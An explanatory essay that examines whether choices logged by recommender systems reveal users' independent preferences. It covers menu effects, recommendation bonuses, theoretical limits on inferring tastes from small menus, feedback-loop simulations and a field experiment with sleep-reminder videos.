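# Are users' revealed preferences independent of the recommender systems that record them?

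## What it would mean for choices to be independent of the recommender

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Streaming services, shops, news sites and social networks all use them. Netflix had about 7,000 titles on offer in the United States in October 2025. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that most Netflix users engage with recommendations in the top-left block of the home page, which holds five rows of five titles, or about one in 280 of the titles on offer.

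To pick those few, the system needs an estimate of what the user likes, which it usually gets from engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, plays, purchases, likes and watch time) rather than by asking. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes a "dominant narrative" in which the software estimates people's preferences and then uses the estimates to recommend things that are good for them. The log of behaviour then serves as ground truth, meaning the data that engineers treat as correct when they train or evaluate a system. But users made the choices in that log from menus that a recommender had put together. Would a different recommender have found the same preferences in the same people?

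### From a log of choices to the next menu

When a viewer opens a streaming service, the page might show her 25 titles. If she plays an episode of a baking contest, the service logs her account, the title, the time and the minutes she watched. The operator trains a model on millions of these records. One common method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every title a position in an abstract space, described by a short list of numbers. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions* explains that users with similar histories end up close together, as do titles that attract the same users. To predict how relevant a title is to a user, the model multiplies their two lists number by number and adds up the results.

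The model in that experiment used twelve numbers per position, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the viewer is at (0.9, 0.2), a second baking show at (0.8, 0.1) and a police drama at (0.1, 0.9). The baking show scores (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74 and the police drama scores (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.27, so Saturday's page includes the baking show but not the police drama. The log also records whatever she plays on Saturday, and the next round of training uses it. This cycle, in which recommendations affect choices and those choices train the next recommendations, is a feedback loop.

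In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), who work at Google, write that such a procedure would serve users perfectly only if the score matched what the user actually gets out of the item, her tastes stayed fixed, and the predictions held for items unlike any in the training data. They add that none of these conditions holds in practice. Standard methods are nevertheless built on the assumption of fixed tastes. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out that matrix factorisation estimates the missing entries in a single table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and that supposing such a table exists means supposing that nobody's taste changes. Some newer systems, and the model of Zielnicki and colleagues, are exceptions because they recompute a user's tastes from her viewing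 history as it grows.

### Why engineers rely on behaviour

The practical case for learning from choices is strong. Logs are easy to collect because people produce them by using the service. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, and no survey could ask that many people about 7,000 titles.

The alternative is stated preference, which a person reports in a rating, a survey or an instruction. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them. It also says that the industry has largely given up on systems that draw on users' ratings because they predicted behaviour less well, but it offers no measurement for this. If engineers judge a system by how well it predicts clicks, the comparison somewhat favours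 click data, although predicting what someone will want to watch tonight is a large part of a recommender's job.

Engagement also seems to track, at least roughly, something that matters to subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, describe engagement and variety of viewing as strongly correlated with long-term satisfaction and with whether customers keep paying, but they decline to say precisely how much better off viewers are. A theoretical result also supports the ordinary approach. Lankireddy and colleagues analysed a learning algorithm that treats tastes as fixed even though its own recommendations shift them, and found conditions under which it still learns the population's preferences. However, those are the preferences after the recommendations have shifted them, so the result doesn't show what they would have been otherwise.

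### What a choice reveals

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. Economists had long explained what people buy by the utility they get from it, which nobody could measure directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets of goods and took the first, she has revealed that she prefers it to the second. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose from the available options.

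The inference from choices to preferences requires the choices to be consistent, in the sense defined by Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference. As the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* states it, if someone picks x when she could have had y, she will not pick y while she could still have x, however prices or her income change. To test the axiom, an observer must know what the person could have had on both occasions. For example, someone who buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday doesn't violate it if the shop had run out of tea on Tuesday.

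The theory therefore doesn't cover options that weren't available. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe the basic datum of choice theory as a pair consisting of the set on offer and the item the person took from it. Market researchers design surveys in the same way. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) mentions their technique of choice-based conjoint analysis, in which each set of options is a question and the pick is the answer. A viewing log is incomplete by this standard if it records the titles people played but not the titles on the page.

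People can also break the weak axiom in an orderly way, and then the menu matters even more. Rubinstein and Salant consider a traveller who first strikes out any hotel for which another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then chooses from the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both counts. Given a list of A, B and C, she strikes out C and chooses A. If B is not on the list, she has no reason to strike out C, and she chooses it over A. She uses the same method both times, but her choice between A and C depends on whether the list includes B, which she doesn't choose. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) discusses the same kind of pattern in aggregate data, where the split between two products depends on which third product is offered with them. People who choose this way may have no single ranking that a log could reveal.

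### Three routes from the recommender into the choice

In statistics, an independent variable is one whose value comes from outside the process under study. Economists call such a variable exogenous. A user's preference is independent of the recommender if causes outside the system fix it, so that it would be the same under a different recommender. Preferences can be independent in this sense even though choices always depend on the options offered, in a corner shop as much as on a streaming service. That dependence isn't a problem as long as an observer can infer the preference from the choice and the options.

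Inferring preferences from choices is easier in Samuelson's setting, where market prices and a shopper's income determine what she can afford, and her past purchases barely affect the prices. A recommender selects the options it shows a user by predicting the user's taste. The people who see the baking contest at the top of the page are mostly those the system already expected to like baking contests. As Zielnicki and colleagues stress, this makes it unclear whether they play it because of their taste or because it was recommended.

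A small model helps to keep the possibilities apart. It simplifies the one that Zielnicki and colleagues use. Let S be the menu, let u_j be how much the user likes item j, let r_j equal 1 if the system promotes j (by giving it the big picture at the top, say) and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the recommendation bonus, the extra pull that an item gains from promotion. Then, for any item j on the menu:

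chance of choosing j from S = exp(u_j + b·r_j) / (1 + the sum of exp(u_k + b·r_k) over every item k in S)

The 1 in the denominator stands for closing the app and watching nothing. An item off the menu has no chance at all. Formulas of this kind belong to the family of random utility models, in which, as Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, in *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates*, define them, a user's utilities vary at random from one occasion to the next and she takes whichever available item comes out highest. Two further links close the loop. The user's next u may depend on the S she has just seen, and the next S depends on her past choices. (The Netflix model is richer. Its users can search the whole catalogue, and it has a separate bonus for each title in each of three regions of the page. This simple formula also can't produce the traveller's behaviour, since it keeps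 the odds between two hotels the same whatever else is on the list.)

The recommender can enter at three points:

1. Through S, it limits which comparisons anyone ever observes.
2. Through b·r_j, it makes an item more likely to win while the user's taste stays the same.
3. Through the next u, it changes the taste.

The limited menu is the easiest to overlook, because a list of plays doesn't show what the viewer was never offered. If the police drama never appears on the page, the log shows zero plays whether the viewer would have loved it or hated it. Pires et al. (2025), in *The paradox of platform recommendations*, use "exposure bias" for the related tendency of users to interact more with items that a system shows them more often. More data of the same kind may not help. Chierichetti, Giacchini and Kumar have shown that even with complete knowledge of people's choices from small menus,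 a platform can be unable to identify the best item in a larger set.

The recommendation bonus can make a viewer's log misrepresent her tastes. Suppose she likes a heist film and a football documentary equally, with u = 0 for both, and the page holds nothing else. Without promotion, the model gives her a one-in-three chance each of watching the film, the documentary or nothing. If the system promotes the heist film with a bonus of b = 1.1, its chance rises to about 60% and the other two fall to about 20% each, because exp(1.1) is about 3. An analyst who ignores promotion will conclude that she likes heist films much more than football. If the system promotes the film every time it shows it, the analyst can't correct this mistake from the data. Her choices depend only on the sum u + b, so a taste of 0 with a bonus of 1.1 fits them exactly as well as a taste of 1.1 with no bonus.

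Such a bonus can have innocent causes. A recommendation can tell a viewer that a film exists and that people like her enjoyed it. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models users who choose according to their beliefs about items they haven't tried, and recommendations affect their choices by changing those beliefs. This may help the users. Sometimes, though, people choose an item only because of its position. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without opening either, so that an observer wrongly concludes he had a view about the candidates. The Netflix researchers have tried to measure how large the bonus is on a real service.

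A preference shift is a change in what the user likes, not in what she sees. It would occur if, after a month of baking shows, the viewer enjoyed them more than she would have under another recommender. Franklin and colleagues argue that such shifts are ordinary, since behaviour often gives rise to preferences. But they are hard to detect from the log alone. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that when a system gets better at predicting its users, it may have learned more about them, they may have changed, or it may have trained them to behave in the way that its objective rewards. A model that allows tastes to change doesn't resolve this, because an estimate of u that rises after someone watches a baking show could reflect a new liking or an old one that the system has only now detected. Zielnicki and colleagues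 say that separating the two was not their main aim.

The limited menu and the recommendation bonus would distort the data even if users' tastes never changed. They are faults in the inference, and engineers can do something about them. For the menu, the operator can record what each page contained and occasionally show items that the model would have left out. For the bonus, it can vary promotion for reasons unrelated to taste, ideally at random, and then estimate b and subtract it. Critics of recommenders sometimes treat all the routes as manipulation, which makes the problem look more sinister and harder to solve than it is.

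Neither remedy accounts for a preference shift. Even a perfectly corrected log would show what the viewer likes today, including any tastes the recommender gave her. To detect such a shift, a researcher has to compare similar people over time under different recommenders, or with none. If their tastes come to differ, the designer must decide whether to serve the taste the viewer has or the one she would otherwise have had, and can't settle that from the log.

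## What choices from small menus cannot show

Suppose an operator had none of the data problems described so far. It records every menu in full, promotes nothing, and has users whose tastes never change. It has observed enough choices to know exactly what share of users would pick each item from every possible menu of up to ten items. The result from Chierichetti and colleagues mentioned earlier (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) applies even to this operator. An example with three films shows why.

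### Three audiences with the same pairwise choices

Suppose the service has three films, A, B and C, and shows two at a time. In a mixed audience, all six possible rankings are equally common. In a split audience, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a love-or-hate audience, half the people rank B first, half rank it last, and A and C come in either order equally often.

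| Audience | Any pair of films | Favourite is A | Favourite is B | Favourite is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50/50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Split | 50/50 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Love-or-hate | 50/50 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

From pairwise shares, the service learns how many people prefer B to A and how many prefer B to C. But B is someone's favourite only if that person prefers it to both, and the shares don't show how many people do. In the love-or-hate audience, everyone who prefers B to A also prefers it to C, while in the split audience nobody does. Based on the pairwise shares alone, B could be the favourite of anywhere from none to half of the audience. The safest estimate is a quarter, which could be off by up to a quarter of the audience in either direction.

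Observing choices from a menu of all three films would resolve the ambiguity, so the example shows only that exact recovery can fail for menus one film larger than those observed. Small errors wouldn't trouble an engineer much. For a real catalogue, the important question is whether choices from small menus are enough to approximately predict choices from very large ones.

### The k² horizon

Chierichetti and colleagues (2024) answer this for random utility models in general. They treat an audience as a probability for each possible ranking of n items. A person drawn at random picks the item on the menu that she ranks highest. They assume nothing else about tastes, but everyone has to pick something, so the model can't represent a user who closes the app.

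Their positive result concerns an item s and a set T of |T| rivals. Suppose two audiences give s the same share in every menu made up of s and at most c·√(|T|·ln(1/ε)) of those rivals, where c is a fixed constant. Then the shares they give s in the menu containing all the rivals differ by at most ε, for any ε between 2^(−|T|) and 1/3. So an analyst who knows the share of s in each of the small menus can predict its share in the full menu to within ε. Cutting the error from 10 percentage points to 1 requires menus only about 1.4 times as large.

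Much smaller menus are not enough. For any constant ε between 0 and 1, and any large enough catalogue of n items, there are two audiences that agree exactly on every menu of up to some constant multiple of √n items, but differ sharply on the full catalogue. One particular item is the favourite of more than a share 1 − ε of one audience and less than a share ε of the other. If ε is 0.01, those shares are over 99% and under 1%. Menus of about √n items are therefore both necessary and sufficient for a catalogue of n items, so menus of up to k items allow prediction for catalogues of up to about k² items.

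An earlier paper, *Discrete choice, permutations, and reconstruction* (2018), had ruled out only menus of size 2^O(√log n), which grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

*A method for evaluating discoverability and navigability of recommendation algorithms* reports that real sites show between 4 and 12 recommendations at once, or between 16 and 144 when squared. The busiest block of Netflix's home page has 25 titles, which gives 625 when squared, and a catalogue of 7,000 would need menus of about 84. These are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem gives the rate of growth but not the constants.

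The square root comes from counting how many rivals an item beats. Let w be the number of films that a randomly drawn person ranks below B. B is her favourite when w = n − 1. B's average share across all pairs is the average of w divided by n − 1. Menus of three add the average of w², menus of four the average of w³, and so on. If an analyst averages B's shares over all menus of each size and combines those averages, the resulting estimate is the average of some polynomial in w, of degree at most k − 1. To work for every audience, the polynomial has to stay near 0 for every w up to n − 2 and then jump to about 1 at n − 1. A low-degree polynomial can't jump that fast. Polynomials do bend most sharply near the ends of a range, though, and since the jump is at the end, a degree of about √n is enough. (With three films and only pairs, the best polynomial is w/2 − 1/4. It is off by exactly 1/4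 at each value of w, which is where the estimate of a quarter came from.)

Chierichetti and colleagues construct each audience by drawing, for each person, a random set of rivals to rank below the target item. They shuffle that set into the places below the target and the remaining rivals into the places above it. The two audiences differ only in how likely each set is. The probabilities come from a theorem that Bogdanov and co-authors proved in 2016 for cryptography. It gives two ways of drawing a string of zeros and ones such that every low-degree polynomial has the same average under both, but the string of all ones is almost certain under one and almost absent under the other. Each digit stands for a rival, and a one means that the target ranks above it, so all ones means that the target is the person's favourite. The target's share of choices from a small menu is the average of a low-degree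 polynomial, so it is the same in both audiences. The other items' shares match too, because they follow from the target's.

The theorem assumes that the analyst sees menus of every size up to k. If every page has exactly k slots, the analyst can infer much less. To adapt an example from the same paper, suppose a catalogue of 7,000 titles contains ten special ones, each the favourite of a tenth of the audience. Each person ranks their favourite first, then the 6,990 ordinary titles in random order, then the other nine special titles. On any page of ten, every title gets exactly a tenth of the choices, just as it would if all tastes were random. Showing titles in pairs would expose the pattern, but misleadingly, since a special title would lose to an ordinary one nine times out of ten. An operator can avoid this particular problem by varying the length of its menus. Some variation already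 happens, since Amazon recommended between five and eight items depending on screen resolution.

### Hidden gems

Chierichetti and colleagues (2026) use "hidden gems" to mean items that many users prefer but the platform can't detect. In the most striking cases, even if the platform knows that millions of users favour one particular item, it can't identify that item better than by guessing at random. For example, suppose every menu is a pair of titles. Half the viewers rank one title above all 6,999 others, the other half rank it below all of them, and everyone orders the rest at random. Every pair then splits 50/50, so an analyst who knows that such a title exists has only a one-in-7,000 chance of naming it. Menus of three would reveal the title, because it would be chosen from half the menus that included it instead of a third. But the theorem guarantees that there are audiences with subtler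 patterns of preference for which larger menus also fail to reveal the title.

A model can explain past choices without identifying the audience that made them. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates*, developed a practical way to fit rankings to data on small menus. Their method assigns a probability to each ranking to minimise the average gap between predicted and observed shares. Given the pairwise data on A, B and C, it could return any of the three audiences in the table, because each gives a gap of zero.

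A worst-case theorem doesn't show that real audiences are like this, so Chierichetti and colleagues also studied several datasets. They report hidden gems in real ones of moderate size. In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Some Algorithmic Problems for the Web Economy*, Giacchini takes the theory and the tests together as evidence of a significant gap in what current platforms can infer. The tests make it harder to dismiss the constructed audiences as curiosities, but they fall far short of showing that a streaming service is missing its subscribers' favourite films, because the service has information that the theorem leaves out.

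The theorem starts from a table of shares for each menu, with no record of which choices came from the same person. A streaming service has that record and could use it to tell the three audiences apart. If the people who chose A over B were then offered B and C, a third of them would choose B in the mixed audience, all of them in the split audience, and none in the love-or-hate audience. If a viewer's ranking stayed fixed and she could judge unseen titles accurately, a service could find her favourite by carrying her choice from each 25-title page over to the next. It would need 292 pages to get through 7,000 titles.

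No viewer would put up with that, and her ranking would change as soon as she had watched the winner. If her tastes also vary independently from one occasion to the next, as random utility models allow, linking her choices adds no information. So a real service fills the gaps in her history with data from people who resemble her. Matrix factorisation, for example, assumes that a short list of numbers captures her tastes. The simple kind of choice formula introduced earlier, in which each film has the same utility for everybody, assumes even more. Fitted to the pairwise data, it would give B a third of the first places in all three audiences. That is right for the mixed audience, but the pairwise data don't support it over the alternatives.

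In an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found that improvements to the recommender raised total viewing and moved some of it from the most popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The most niche titles hardly gained. Viewing figures alone can't show whether some of these are hidden gems that even the better system failed to find or whether few people would enjoy them.

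### Items that the log treats as disliked

Real logs are far less complete than the table the theorem assumes. A catalogue of 7,000 titles has about 8 × 10³¹ possible menus of ten, and a recommender shows only a tiny, deliberately selected fraction of them. This selection causes the exposure bias described earlier.

The error often enters when engineers turn the log into a table with a 1 wherever a viewer played a title and a 0 everywhere else. A 0 can mean either that the viewer saw the title and passed over it or that the viewer never saw it. Suppose a service with 1,000 viewers shows a baking contest to 900 of them, of whom 90 play it, and a police drama to 100, of whom 30 play it. In the table, 9% of viewers played the contest and 3% played the drama. Among viewers who saw each title, the figures are 10% and 30%. A title that nobody saw gets 0%, and a model trained to reproduce the table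 will learn not to recommend it.

Retraining can then keep an unrated item off the menu. *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives*, a study of software that suggests accounts of people's recovery from mental health problems, describes a loop in which participants can rate only items that already have many high ratings, while unrated items are never recommended and so stay unrated. The loop can leave a good part of a catalogue out of reach. *A method for evaluating discoverability and navigability of recommendation algorithms*, mentioned above, measured the largest set of items in which people could get from any item to any other by following recommendations. That set held between 11% and 99% of the catalogue with five recommendations beside each item, and between 43% and 100% with twenty, depending on the algorithm and the dataset.

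Operators may not notice, because they test a new model on clicks from pages that the old one assembled. A title that never appeared has no clicks, so the new model's score does not fall if it leaves the title out again. *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* reaches a similar conclusion using theoretical models. In these models, a system with an incomplete description of items or of users' aims can keep serving some people items that lower their satisfaction, with no sign of the failure in its own data. This can happen even if the behaviour it learns from is a reasonable guide to satisfaction on the whole.

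### Models that record the menu

To correct the false zeros, a system can store what each page contained and train on choices from those menus. A title then loses credit only when someone could have chosen it but chose something else. The model can also account for the other titles on the page.

For example, suppose a thriller appears only beside a hit film and wins 20% of the choices, while a sitcom appears only beside a dull quiz show and wins 60%. The sitcom's raw rate is three times the thriller's. Suppose the log also includes pages that pair the hit with the quiz show, and the hit wins 95% of those choices. The odds against the quiz show are then 19 to 1 for the hit and 1.5 to 1 for the sitcom, which implies odds of about 12.7 to 1 for the hit over the sitcom. The hit's odds over the thriller are only 4 to 1, so the thriller should beat the sitcom about 76% of the time, although no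 viewer saw the two together.

The chain behind this correction works only if the odds between two titles reflect a single utility for each, shared by everyone or at least by everyone the model treats as alike. If fans of the thriller are different people from fans of the sitcom, the 76% could be badly wrong, for the same reason that B's share of first places couldn't be worked out from pairs. A menu-aware model removes the false zeros, but it then uses its formula to extrapolate to comparisons missing from the data, and those estimates can only be as good as the formula.

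Listing the titles on the page may not be enough, either. In *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) analyse a model in which an item's popularity and position affect choices along with its quality. To separate these influences, an operator has to log where each title appeared and any sign of popularity displayed beside it.

A record of the menu also does not explain why the service showed a title to some viewers and not to others. The police drama's 30% play rate came from 100 viewers whom the recommender had picked. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 viewers are crime fans. The system showed the drama to each fan with a probability of 0.4 and to everyone else with a probability of 0.025, so 80 fans and 20 others saw it, and 28 fans and 2 others played it. Statisticians correct for this selection with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each play by the probability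 that the viewer would be shown the title. The fans' plays count as 28 / 0.4 = 70 and the others' as 2 / 0.025 = 80. If all 1,000 viewers had been shown the drama, an estimated 150 would have played it, which is 15%, or half the raw rate.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Each of the two plays by non-fans counts as forty, so one more or one fewer would have moved the estimate to 19% or 11%. If the system never shows the drama to non-fans, their probability of being shown it is zero, and the method would have to divide by zero. No reweighting of the log can recover what they would have done.

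### What random menus can repair

To keep those probabilities above zero, the operator can fill some slots at random. One random slot per page can be enough to judge single titles quickly. If two million viewers each open one page a day, every title in a catalogue of 7,000 appears in a random slot about 286 times a day and passes 1,000 appearances on the fourth day. If the position of the random slot varies independently of the title, prominent placement doesn't favour one title over another. A low score under those conditions is evidence that viewers rarely choose the title when they see it.

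This gives viewers some worse recommendations, but the harm may be smaller than it looks. Knight describes a theoretical model in which a moderate amount of imprecision improves users' welfare, because they get a break from overused content and have time to come to like unfamiliar content. Beyond some point, more randomness makes them worse off. The benefit depends on the model's assumption that recommendations affect tastes, so it doesn't apply to an audience whose tastes are fixed. Letting people browse, which the recovery-narratives study recommends, can also expose neglected items without taking up a recommendation slot. But browsing is a weaker source of data because the people who go looking for an item are unlikely to be typical.

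We can learn little from either method about how tastes combine. A catalogue of 7,000 titles contains about 24.5 million pairs. If each of the two million viewers saw only one random pair a day, showing each pair 1,000 times would take more than 33 years. For menus of three, it would take about 78,000 years. Even with unlimited time, random menus would not extend the k² horizon, because the theorem already assumes exact knowledge of every menu of up to k items.

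To learn more about people's tastes without assuming more about them, a service needs larger menus or choices it can link to the same person. Larger menus take more attention to read. The rough square-root rule implies that a catalogue of 7,000 titles needs menus of about 84, and a viewer shown 84 titles may well pick one near the top without considering the rest. She would then be choosing from a much smaller menu than the one in the log.

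## What happens when a recommender learns from choices it prompted

Learning what people like can be hard even with a small catalogue. Suppose a site has two videos and shows each visitor one of them. The probability of a click is always one half, whichever video the site shows. The system shows each video once, then always shows the one with the higher click rate so far.

With probability 1/2, exactly one of the two videos gets a click on its first showing. Its click rate starts at 100% and drifts towards 50%, but can't fall to zero because it already has a click. The other video's rate is zero, so the system never shows it again. With probability 1/4, neither video gets a click on its first showing, and once one of them is clicked, the system shows only that one. So in three cases out of four, the log ends up with a click rate of about 50% for one video and 0% for the other, even though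 visitors like both equally.

The system can also settle on the worse video. If visitors click on one video 60% of the time and on the other 40%, there is a 16% chance that the worse one gets a click on its first trial and the better one doesn't, in which case the site shows the worse one permanently.

Longer trials make such mistakes rarer but don't rule them out. Suppose each of the original videos is shown ten times, and one gets six clicks while the other gets three. The first video's measured click rate will probably settle near 50% as the system keeps showing it, but the second's will stay at 30%. The system can correct an overestimate because it keeps collecting data on the item, but it can't correct an underestimate once it stops showing the item. The random slots described earlier would supply the missing data, and real services also learn about an item from searches and from other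 users, so the two-video site is an extreme case.

### Retraining when tastes are fixed

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) is an early account of the problem, based on simulated communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrive at each of 100 steps. Each item has a fixed utility to each user, between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the item's twenty attributes match the user's weights for them. Users know roughly 98% of this utility in advance.

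At each step, every user chooses exactly one item that she has not chosen before. She multiplies each item's known utility by a discount for its position on the list, n^(−0.8) for the nth place, and picks the item with the highest result. She therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if its known utility is more than about 6.3 times as high.

Chaney and colleagues tested four ordinary kinds of recommender. One ranks items by how many people have chosen them, one matches items' attributes to a user's past choices, one uses matrix factorisation, and one relies on the choices of a user's social contacts. They compared these with a recommender that orders items at random and an ideal one that orders them by true utility. In one set-up, the system gathers data for 50 steps, trains once and then runs for another 50. In the other, it gathers data for ten steps and then retrains at each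 of the remaining 90 on all choices made so far.

To measure how alike users become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had taken divided by the number either had taken. Two people who have each taken 50 items, 20 of them in common, score 20/80, or 0.25. The researchers subtracted the score the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat.

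After a single round of training, users became slightly more similar than ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one raised similarity above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal also tended to be the most similar to their partners. This is only a correlation, but it fits Chaney and colleagues' suggestion that people with minority tastes suffer most because a simple model represents them badly.

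The position discount gives the recommender its influence in this simulation. Users know almost exactly what they would enjoy, so without the discount they would ignore the order of the list. In the terms used earlier, each item gets a recommendation bonus that depends on its rank, and retraining counts that bonus as taste. Chaney and colleagues say that their results held for other discounts too. Users also have to choose an item at every step, even when the top of the list is poor, and none of the four systems corrects for its own influence. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data both raised utility and reduced similarity, so the simulation is best read as a case against retraining on uncorrected data.

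In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, without the original code, and ran it 400 times for each recommender. They also found much more excess similarity under repeated retraining, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. But they had to guess at details that turned out to matter, such as whether a new item stays on a user's list after its first appearance, and their version makes the same assumptions about people as the original.

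Chaney and colleagues point out that researchers, like operators, test new methods on logs that an older recommender shaped. Many compare methods on ratings from MovieLens, a film site that recommends by finding patterns across its users' ratings. Methods that work the same way therefore probably look better on those data than they should.

### How variety can rise for each person and fall overall

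Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than people's tastes justify. The two-video site is the simplest case, since one of two equally good videos ends up with nearly all the clicks. Lucherini and colleagues write that such a bias could make users behave more alike and let a few creators capture the market. It doesn't necessarily narrow what each person consumes.

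Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 Americans, grouped into 1,561 categories such as coffee and vitamins. They then simulated two more years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a shopper chooses from the recommender's list of twenty with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses from a set made up of 40% general bestsellers, 40% things she often buys and 20% random things she has never bought.

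The study measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally over items and approaches 1 as they concentrate on a single item. Raising the adoption rate from zero to one lowered the average coefficient for individual shoppers' purchases by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, so individuals spread their purchases more evenly. For most algorithms, variety across the whole market fell, by as much as 28%.

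An example with 100 shoppers shows how each person's purchases can become more evenly spread while the market's become more concentrated. Each shopper makes ten purchases, choosing between coffee and a personal favourite that nobody else wants. Without a recommender, each buys the favourite eight times and coffee twice. With a recommender that promotes coffee to everyone, each buys the favourite five times and coffee five times. Each shopper's Gini coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0. But because everyone has shifted toward the same product, coffee's share of all sales rises from 20% to 50%, and the market's Gini coefficient rises from 0.19 to 0.49.

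The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the algorithm. LightGCN, which passes information along a network linking users to the items they bought, recommended only the twenty bestsellers when shoppers always followed it, and the average overlap between shoppers more than doubled. NeuMF, a neural-network relative of matrix factorisation and the most accurate method tested, reduced the overlap by up to a third and left the market about as varied when shoppers always followed it as when they never did. Accurate prediction therefore does not require popularity bias. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer that found more individual variety and less variety overall, so the pattern is not limited to simulations. The Netflix experiment mentioned earlier suggests the opposite for overall demand.

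*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added listening histories from the music service Last.fm and tested eight algorithms. On the Amazon data, an algorithm called SpectralCF raised the market's Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm, where full adoption of a simple method that recommends items often consumed together increased variety for both individuals and the whole audience.

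The Last.fm data also show a weakness in the measure of individual variety. It covers only the items a person has already consumed, so it can improve when she divides her time more evenly among old favourites. Barlacchi and colleagues found that this happened under SpectralCF, where niche artists gained almost no new listeners.

The 2026 study also tracked each simulation month by month and found that individual variety declined over time at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. This conclusion goes further than their results support. Variety declined even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender, so the decline must come at least partly from the simulated users' own habits. These users draw many of their choices from past favourites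 and current bestsellers, which is itself a feedback loop. Comparing users at the same date under different adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect, and the gain remains in that comparison.

Neither study can show whether people end up with things they like less. The formula for a user's own choices includes an item's overall popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise, but no term for how much the user likes the item. Personal taste enters only through past purchases. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues does give each user a fixed taste, so it can measure lost utility, but its users are entirely invented.

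### A sleep reminder on a short-video platform

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) looked for this feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to bed, as part of the platform's campaign against late-night viewing. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers followed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the rest.

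About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include most of the treated users, who never received a reminder. The overall difference shrank to about 1% and disappeared after six weeks, but night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, and the boost added at most one video to a feed.

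Two checks support the comparison. The effect did not appear among users who never opened the app at night, or in live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed doesn't control.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a loop like the one on the two-video site. In their account, the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected too little data to correct the estimate. They call such feedback "self-censoring". The campaign forced the platform to collect new data, which corrected the estimate, and the platform kept recommending related videos after the boost ended. Similarly, if the two-video site were forced to show the losing video once more and the visitor clicked, that video's click rate would rise from none out of one to one out of two, about level with the winner's.

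The best evidence for this account is that the platform gave a larger share of its recommendations to categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment. The gain was larger for categories more closely linked to celebrity videos. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, but this increase was not clearly related to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, willingness to watch would have risen mostly in related categories. They infer that the system changed its recommendations in response to the new data, although they concede that advertising may have played some part.

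The inference is plausible, but the study has no data on the platform's estimates of anyone's taste, and some details fit poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose 3.9%, while the share for celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly underestimated, rose only 0.6%. The account also predicts the largest correction among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated effects are largest in that group, but they don't differ significantly from those in the group that had seen the most. Another possible explanation is that the platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who got into the habit of staying up later might receive more of whatever it recommends at night, even if its estimate of their tastes hadn't changed.

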